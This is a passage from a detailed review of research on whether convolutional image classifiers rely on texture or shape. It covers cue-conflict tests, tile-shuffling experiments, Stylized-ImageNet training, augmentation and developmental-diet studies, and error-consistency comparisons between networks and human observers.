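That answers a different question, since a network may be able to use both cues and still follow texture when they conflict. The balance also depends on the categories, because the shape score comes from clocks and hourglasses and the texture score from strawberries and coral. Kim and colleagues defend the test partly because training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise the shape preference it measures, whereas the tests of Tartaglini and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues do not show the expected rise. This defence assumes that such training works, but Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images greatly increased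 shape bias while barely improving recognition of whole shapes.

### Suppressing cues in ordinary photographs

Burgert and colleagues degrade one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy a network keeps, instead of setting cues against each other. According to *Rethinking how models "see"*, a page from BIFOLD, the institute where three of the four researchers work, the project began because they wanted to compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images, and the cue-conflict test works only for everyday objects.

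Their experiment used 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. For local shape they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, and for colour they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from an alphabetical list of category names, with no icons. Each figure below is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

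| Cue suppressed | Accuracy kept by ResNet-50 | Accuracy kept by people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% | 100% |
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Global shape (3 × 3 tiles) | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 tiles) | 28% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends on local shape far more than on texture. It relied more on local shape in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, the network kept 62% of its accuracy when a filter removed texture, and 24% without local shape. Networks trained on satellite images lost a great deal of accuracy under the same texture filter, which shows that the filter can detect a reliance on fine texture.

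The comparison between 80% and 28% is still uneven because the two alterations differ in strength. On 800 ImageNet photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the fine-scale variation, their measure of texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of their measure of shape. ResNet-50 might well have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. They acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it.

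Shuffling also creates new edges where unrelated tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues copied these seams onto photographs whose tiles were still in the right order. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. The seams therefore account for part of the drop, though they also interrupt some of the object's contours.

Two other choices affect the exact figures. Most of the photographs were ones that ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the sample was not neutral. An answer also counted as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the network's top answer counted regardless of probability, the figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, still less than half the human figure.

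### Why BagNets succeed where shuffled images fail

The 28% figure seems to contradict the success of the BagNets. If small patches are enough in any arrangement, shuffling tiles should do little harm.

The size of the tiles explains this result. A 6 × 6 grid divides a 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels, the size used by the most accurate BagNet, fits inside one tile in only about 2% of its possible positions. Everywhere else it crosses a seam and mixes pieces of unrelated tiles. About 37% of 17-pixel patches and about 65% of 9-pixel patches fit inside one tile. With the 3 × 3 grid, which reduced ResNet-50's accuracy much less, about 43% of the 33-pixel patches do.

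The 6 × 6 shuffle thus destroys nearly all the larger patches as well as their arrangement. A network that only counted features about 33 pixels wide would probably do badly on these images too. Running the BagNets on them would test this directly. Brendel and Bethge had noted that it is hard to scramble an image without damaging its local features, because a network's filters cover overlapping regions. They therefore scrambled photographs by texture synthesis, which reduced VGG-16's accuracy much less.

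The two results are compatible if ordinary CNNs rely on structures a few dozen pixels across. The 28% is evidence against the idea that ResNet-50 relies only on very fine patterns, since many of those survive the shuffle. It doesn't show that the network needs the object's overall shape.

### Texture or local shape?

These structures can be called texture or local shape, depending partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues use a definition that allows a texture to contain small shapes as long as they repeat. Burgert and colleagues define texture by repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. Kim and colleagues require a texture to keep repeating within patches of several sizes, and treat geometric structure that doesn't repeat as shape.

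A shelf of bottles is a texture under the 2018 definition. But each bottle has a contour, which Burgert and colleagues count as local shape in their objection to the cue-conflict images. The shelf probably isn't a texture under Kim and colleagues' stricter definition, because a small patch of it shows part of one bottle and no repetition. Zebra stripes are a texture under all of these definitions, yet their strong edges can survive a bilateral filter. Shuffling leaves many of the stripes intact, which fits the finding that zebras were among the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape.

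Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. The texture hypothesis of 2018 was that textures matter more to CNNs than *global* shapes, and it did not clearly cover local shape. ResNet-50's large loss from small tiles and modest loss from large ones fits that claim quite well. But beaks and fingers are not textures, even under the 2018 definition. If networks depend heavily on such parts, as the BagNets and the suppression experiment suggest, "biased towards texture" is a misleading description of what they do with ordinary photographs.

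The Tübingen researchers seem not to have published a reply to the critiques of 2025 and 2026. The controls in their original paper come closest to one. The filled silhouettes, which confined the texture to the object, only partly address the objection about backgrounds, since the networks' texture bias was weaker there. The control in which people tried to follow the texture used the same icon screen, so it can't rule out an effect of the icons. Geirhos also co-authored the later study by Gavrikov and colleagues, which continued to use the cue-conflict images.

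### A test of whole shape

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that does not depend on what one calls the local detail. They used an image generator to make visual anagrams, pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. One pair, for example, shows a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same fur-like strokes and fragments of contour, so a network cannot tell them apart by texture or by local shape within the pieces.

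The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly, so guessing would succeed on average once in 81 pairs. Unlike shape bias, this score can't be raised just by suppressing texture. Across the 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. Here too, people answered by clicking on icons, but each picture had one correct answer, so the icons could not favour one cue over another.

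ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, or 17%, while the best networks came close to the human score. The three BagNets solved between one and four pairs. This suggests that a network can't pass using only the small details where neighbouring pieces meet.

A network trained on photographs may fail partly because the pictures look like paintings. Doshi and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' internal features for pictures that all had this style. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces, even in the final layer. In one of the highest-scoring networks, this pattern reversed in the later layers, where the two pictures of the same animal had more similar features.

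## What causes the texture preference, and does removing it make networks more robust?

A network's preference for texture could come from its architecture or from its training images and procedures. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by training the same architecture, ResNet-50, on different images. If the network learned to use shape once texture stopped being useful, its architecture could not be the obstacle. They also expected a network that relied on shape to cope better with noise and bad weather, which leave most of an object's outline intact. Later work supports their conclusion about the cause but gives less support to the link between shape and robustness.

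### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by rendering every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, keeping the original label. One lemur might be drawn in thick blue brushstrokes and the next in fine pencil hatching, so the surface pattern no longer indicates the class, while the large contours mostly remain.

The style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues, which adjusts each picture step by step, would have taken far too long for a whole dataset. They used a faster one called AdaIN, which runs the photograph and the painting through a CNN and then rescales each of the photograph's feature maps:

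$$\hat{X}_i = \sigma_i^{painting}\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i^{photo}}{\sigma_i^{photo}} + \mu_i^{painting}$$

Here $X_i$ is the photograph's feature map *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a map. The rescaled map has the painting's overall statistics, but its high and low values stay where they were, which preserves the layout. A second network turns the maps back into a picture. The cue-conflict images were made with the slower technique, so the change of method also meant that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was not tested on images made the same way as its training images.

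Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which can only use small patches, on the repainted images to check that the repainting had removed the useful local detail. The figures are top-5 accuracies.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
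| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

On ordinary photographs, a network that saw the whole image scored 6.5 points higher than a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches. On the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, the gap was 30 points, so a network has to combine distant parts of the picture to do well there. The BagNet still got almost half the repainted images right, so some local information survives the repainting, probably in the contours of parts such as beaks and wheels.

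An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 16.4% on the repainted images, while the one trained on repainted images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them. This difference may overstate the advantage of learning shape, because the second network started from weights already trained on ImageNet and may have kept some of what they contained.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%, so a network with this architecture can evidently classify by shape.

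### Accuracy, object detection and distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues compared four ways of training the same network. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first answer. The detection test uses photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, and the network must name each object and draw a box around it. mAP50 is its average precision when a box must overlap the true one by at least half to count as correct. The last column gives the error on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. This error is relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

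| Training images | ImageNet top-1 | Detection (mAP50) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains in the lower two rows to a more shape-based representation, but their own table gives reason to doubt that explanation. The network in the second row, which has the 81% shape bias, did no better than the ordinary network at detection or on ImageNet-C. The network in the last row, which did best on accuracy and detection, seems to have lost most of what it had learned from the repainted images. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured its accuracy on a 16-category set of such images at 45%. The network in the third row, which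 had not had the final round of ImageNet training, scored 91%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 37%.

There is some evidence, though, that the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet is more robust. It gets 40% of undamaged photographs wrong, so if it matches the ordinary network on damaged ones, the damage must have reduced its accuracy less. In separate tests using distortions that the Tübingen group had already tried on people, it beat the ordinary network under random noise, reduced contrast and several kinds of scrambling. It came close to human accuracy without having trained on any of these distortions.

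Blur was the exception to the gains in robustness. On ImageNet-C, training only on repainted images reduced the network's error from 79.8 to 71.2 for one type of noise, but raised it from 74.7 to 88.8 for out-of-focus pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. The result for blur fits poorly with the explanation by shape, because blurring removes fine texture and leaves an object's overall form in place. A network that recognised objects by their global shape should have found blur one of the easier distortions.

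### Which part of ordinary training matters

Hermann and colleagues looked for the source of the texture preference in training. They first tested whether texture is easier than shape for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify either the shape or the texture in images that had a separate label for each.

The cleanest of their three image sets consisted of Navon figures, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. Each figure is a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Both come from the same alphabet and differ only in size, so neither is harder to name in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to do so. A BagNet with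 17-pixel patches was better at naming the small letters.

So CNNs have no general difficulty with shape, and Hermann and colleagues next looked at how photographs are altered during training. One standard step is random cropping. Each time the training program uses a photograph, it cuts out a random piece, anywhere from 8% to 100% of the area, and resizes it to the usual size. A small piece of a dog may contain plenty of fur and no recognisable outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. But accuracy fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% in ResNet-50. Later papers sometimes report the cropping result backwards. Burgert and colleagues, for instance, list cropping among the techniques that increase shape bias.

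Changing the photographs' appearance has the opposite effect to random crops. Hermann and colleagues reasoned that most pictures in these datasets were taken in good light, whereas people see the same object in sun, shade and dusk. At first, they distorted the colours, blurred the images or added noise in half of the training examples. Each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it.

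| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
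| + changes in three-quarters of examples | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of correctly named shapes more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias did not come only from worse recognition of textures. No paintings were involved. In the last three rows, shape bias increased further, but ordinary accuracy fell by several points and accuracy on sketches barely improved.

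Class labels were another possible cause. Many dog breeds have much the same outline, so a network may have to look at the coat to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested networks whose filters were learned without class labels. A ResNet-50 trained to tell which way up a photograph was had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the version trained with labels. One trained to match altered copies of the same photograph had a shape bias of only 14.4%. SimCLR, a more elaborate matching method, reached 37.0%, but ordinary labelled training with SimCLR's colour changes and blur reached 40.4%, so the image changes seem to have mattered more than the training objective.

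Architecture made even less difference. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, scored 20.2%, close to the matching CNN's 23.2%. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

None of these factors alone accounts for the texture preference. Networks trained with centre crops or without labels still followed texture most of the time. But the largest shifts all came from changing the images, which agrees with the Stylized-ImageNet result. "The data" here includes how engineers choose to crop the photographs, as well as what the photographs show.

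### Separating shape from stylisation

Repainting a training set makes texture useless for recognising objects and makes the images far more varied, and either effect might produce robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects using edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. An edge map keeps an object's contours, removes its texture and adds no painter's style.

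Mummadi and colleagues used 20 ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained each network first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one in the Tübingen paper, where that accuracy varied by 16 points. They then counted the shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images. The table below shows the shape bias calculated from those counts and, in the last column, the average accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.

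| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

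The network trained with edge maps named the shape four times as often as the ordinary network, but did slightly worse on damaged images. The most robust network was trained on blends that still contained the original textures, and only the ordinary network gave fewer shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles make a network robust and that the shape bias is a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings. The results were similar with three other architectures, and a smaller comparison on 200 classes showed a similar pattern.

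They also say that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than repainted photographs do. That holds for the number of shape answers and for a test in which they shuffled the tiles of an image. By the Tübingen ratio, repainted photographs produced the stronger bias, 94% against 75%, because the network trained on them almost never chose the texture. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this ranking, because by either measure edge maps raised shape bias well above the ordinary network's without any gain in robustness.

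A defender of the shape explanation could reply that networks trained on edge maps learn an unusually fragile kind of shape. Noise adds false edges and blur removes true ones, so a network that relies on thin lines may fail for reasons that would not affect one that used an object's overall form. The experiment rules out the claim that more shape bias means more robustness, but some ways of using shape may still help.

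Mummadi and colleagues also froze all the filters in the ordinary network and adjusted only the scale and offset applied to each feature map, which amounts to turning existing features up or down. After adjustment on blurred images, accuracy on blur rose from 43% to 77%. After adjustment on repainted images, the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130. The results suggest that ordinary training already produces some robust features and some that respond to shape but gives them little weight, though the method isn't a practical remedy because it needs examples of the damage in advance. This fits what Hermann and colleagues had found in the later layers of their networks. A simple classifier using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%.

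### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper asked whether shape bias predicts how well a network generalises. Earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures, which differ in many other ways, so they collected 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. None had used labelled images from outside ImageNet. They tested all of them on ordinary photographs, damaged photographs, and sketches, cartoons and other renditions, as well as on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make a network fail. A few of the networks show how loose the connection is:

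| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Updated training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% |
| Photographs mixed with other pictures (PixMix) | 26% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 29.2% |
| Two distortion methods combined (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
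| Training against strong adversarial attacks | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% |

The updated recipe improved the network's performance on every test in the table while lowering its shape bias. The two networks with the highest shape bias did worse on damaged photographs than the original. Across all 48 networks, the only consistent pattern was that those with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with how well they recognised sketches and other renditions, as expected, since such images lack the usual textures.

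Hermann and colleagues had compared 16 architectures and found the reverse, that the more accurate ones had a *higher* shape bias. The two findings are compatible. A better architecture may extract more of every cue, while training a single architecture to favour shape tends to make it rely less on textures that are useful on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper were therefore right to hold the architecture fixed.

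Their study is also limited because it is correlational, 15 of its 48 networks came from closely similar adversarial training, and it relies on the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training raises shape preference on cue-conflict images more than methods designed to promote shape do, but has no significant effect on their own test. If the cue-conflict score is partly an artefact for such networks, the study's results tell us less about shape than about one way of measuring it. That would give little support to the 2019 claim, which rested on the same measure.

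Researchers have not reached a consensus. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) cites the Tübingen result and still tries to improve corruption robustness by promoting shape bias. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites texture bias as a leading explanation of poor robustness, but also cites the finding that several such explanations fail in large-scale tests.

How much ordinary accuracy a network loses by relying less on texture depends on what it has to recognise. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary CNN with one whose filters sample points further apart and so cover a wider area. They retrained only the last layer of each for six small datasets. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Their own method, which needs less computation,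 leaves the filters unchanged and spreads out only the pooling steps. It gained 1.7 points on traffic signs but lost 0.9 on sketches and 12.8 on dog breeds, so it is a weak remedy. Some of these losses may also come from using filters in conditions they weren't trained for. Still, the dog results support the suspicion that ImageNet's many dog breeds lead networks to rely on coat texture.

### A developmental visual diet

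The largest recent increase in shape bias came from imitating how children's eyesight matures. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule for altering training images. Early in training, the network receives blurred, washed-out, nearly colourless pictures. These become sharper and more colourful as the simulated child grows up, and all testing uses normal images.

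Blur stands in for poor acuity, and a mixture of the colour image with its greyscale version stands in for weak colour vision. Contrast takes more work. Any image can be broken down into waves of light and dark, from broad to very fine, and an infant can't see the faint ones. At age *t*, in months, the program deletes every wave weaker than

$$T_t = \frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

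$P_{max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how fast it falls. With β at 0.0001 and $C_t$ near 0, the program removes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power, which leaves mostly the large-scale structure of the scene. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the program removes nothing.

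Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With normal images throughout, its shape bias was 34% and its accuracy 63.0%. A version trained with a fast simulated childhood, in which each pass through the training images represented four months of development, had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. Slower development raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the slowest gave a shape bias of 90%. Adults score about 96%. These figures are medians over the 16 cue-conflict categories, so they don't correspond exactly to the Tübingen ones, but the increase is far too large for that to matter. The fast version improved both shape bias and accuracy, although one usually rises at the expense of the other.

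Contrast had the largest effect. Alone, it produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three together. Order also mattered, since the network's shape bias ended up clearly lower when Lu and colleagues gave it the same range of alterations in random order. Ordinary data augmentation would not explain that difference.

They also tested the networks on IllusionBench, which doesn't depend on style transfer. In each image, the elements of a scene are arranged to form a shape, such as a cat made out of the buildings of a medieval village. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and the version with the slowest development in 36.2%. The developmental schedule therefore appears to change more than the cue-conflict score. The low figure for stylised training agrees with Doshi and colleagues'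 results on visual anagrams.

The network with the middle schedule was also more robust than the ordinary one. It was about twice as accurate under severe noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images degraded by compression, missing pixels and the like. Unlike the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, it performed well under blur.

This is the best evidence so far that shape bias and robustness are linked, but it has the same weakness as the original evidence. The schedule trains the network on many degraded images, which can make a network robust whatever cues it uses. Lu and colleagues also trained the ordinary network on some blurred and greyscale images, which reduces the difference in training but doesn't remove it. Contrast was the main driver of both shape bias and robustness, which is to be expected whether shape bias caused the robustness or the altered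 images caused both.

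## How alike are networks and people when shown the same images?

Shape bias measures one difference between networks and people, on one artificial kind of image. For a broader comparison, researchers show both the same degraded images and record how fast each one's accuracy falls and which images each gets wrong. Ordinary photographs are little use for this because networks and people both classify about 96% of them correctly when there are only 16 categories. Two systems can reach the same score by different methods, and the difference shows only when the task is hard enough for both to make mistakes.

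### Twelve distortions

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) degraded photographs in twelve ways and collected 82,880 human trials. They used the same 16 categories and brief presentation as the cue-conflict experiment. Two distortions changed only the colours. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, kept only its fine detail, rotated it, scrambled its structure or added random noise. Most distortions came in several strengths, so the researchers could measure how accuracy changed as images went from clean to unrecognisable.

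Three CNNs trained on ImageNet (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did slightly better at low contrast, and much better with blur, rotation, scrambling and noise. At one level of noise, people still named 50–60% of the objects, while all three networks had fallen to 6%, the rate expected from guessing. People also spread their responses fairly evenly over the 16 categories even when they could see very little, whereas ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every very noisy image.

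Geirhos and colleagues then trained new copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion. Every copy beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the architecture could evidently handle such images. But the networks failed to generalise even between two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on eight distortions at once didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on a type of noise left out of the training was only 11–14%, against more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

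People had never practised on most of these distortions either, so their results show that robustness is possible without specific practice. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distorted images to the training data would not close the gap. This was too strong as a general claim, because Stylized-ImageNet and the developmental visual diet both later improved accuracy under noise without adding any noise to the training images. The narrower finding that a network can learn to handle one kind of noise without getting better at handling another still holds.

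Researchers still use the human trials. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses them to compare which categories people and networks mistake for which others.

### Counting shared errors

The distortion study compared accuracies, which measure only how many images a system gets wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed comparing which images each system gets wrong. The idea goes back to the psychologist David Green, who argued in 1964 that a theory of perception should predict the response to each stimulus, not just the average response.

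Simply counting the images on which two observers agree would be misleading, because two accurate observers agree on most images whatever they do. Suppose that they have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and that their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on a share $p_1p_2$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

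Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to check whether two people rate the same material alike. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the images. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that their failures overlap no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means that they tend to fail on different images.

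Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a model in which the second observer copies the first on some images, whether the first is right or wrong, and responds independently on the rest. If their accuracies are equal, κ is the share of images copied. In the example, the second observer copies 25% of the time and agrees by chance on 68% of the remaining 75%, which again gives a total agreement of 0.25 + 0.51 = 0.76.

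The measure ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, that counts as agreement, since both were wrong. So a high value doesn't prove that two systems are using the same strategy, although it is necessary for that.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the existing cue-conflict data, counting an answer as correct if it named the shape:

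| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

Networks agreed with one another far more than people did, even when their designs had little in common. The highest agreement between any pair, 0.793, was between an 18-layer and a 121-layer network from different families. The brain-inspired CORnet-S led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, yet it made nearly the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50.

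### A ceiling on agreement

Geirhos and colleagues took the low values between people and networks as a sign that the two use very different strategies. They also worked out the limits of the measure, which weaken this inference. Two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ can agree on at most a fraction $1-|p_1-p_2|$ of the images, because the more accurate one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong.

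On the cue-conflict images, people named the shape 78% of the time on average and ResNet-50 named it 18% of the time. Even if people had been right on every image that ResNet-50 got right, the two would have agreed (both right or both wrong) on only 40% of images, against 32% by chance, so κ could not have exceeded about 0.12. The reported κ of 0.068 is more than half that maximum. For edge drawings, where the accuracies were 87% and 14%, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.05. Values near zero were therefore almost unavoidable in both experiments, and they add little to the finding that networks name far fewer of these shapes than people do.

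Silhouettes allow a much higher κ, up to about 0.55, since people scored 75% and ResNet-50 scored 54%. This was also the only experiment in which networks with better ImageNet scores made clearly more human-like errors. On ordinary photographs, people and networks had matching accuracies, so κ was not limited in this way, and the better networks agreed with people less. However, that result comes from two human observers and very few errors.

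ResNet-50's consistency with people rose from 0.068 to 0.195 after training on Stylized-ImageNet, a result in favour of shape. But a network that names more of the shapes also has a higher ceiling, so part of this increase probably doesn't come from making the same mistakes as people.

### Seventeen sets of images and 52 networks

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to newer networks. They had to test people again because different participants had seen different images in 2018. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of images: the twelve distortions, plus sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs restyled as paintings.

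Of the 52 networks, 24 were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. The others differed in training objective, amount of training data, or architecture. They included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine them by attention, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. Accuracy and error consistency in the table are averages over all 17 sets.

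| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (CNN) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

The gap in robustness between networks and people had nearly closed. Noisy Student and ViT-L were more accurate than people on average, although no network came close to people on blurred images. The amount of training data mattered most. Adversarially trained networks again had a high shape bias but poor robustness to random damage. Turning the image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

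The gap in error consistency remained. Even CLIP reached only about half the value found between two people, and Noisy Student, by far the most accurate network, made less human-like errors than ResNet-50. Cleaner labels alone did not explain CLIP's better result, because when Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabelled with CLIP's answers, it did no better than one trained on the original labels.

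These averages combine two different results. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate a network was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other twelve, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues saw the results on the first five as real progress towards human-like vision. Some of it may be, but part of the pattern is expected anyway, because a difference in accuracy puts a ceiling on agreement. A network that catches up with people on sketches can agree with them more simply because that difference has shrunk.

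### Why networks resemble one another

The networks still agreed strongly with one another, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts, which are rules that work on those photographs but fail elsewhere. If so, two different architectures trained on ImageNet should agree more than two copies of one architecture trained on different images. A flexible network such as a small vision transformer (ViT-S) should also agree with ResNet-50 more than a BagNet does, because a BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches can't learn most of the rules that the other two can. The table gives each network's error consistency with an ordinary ResNet-50.

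| Images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | ViT-S | BagNet (9 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

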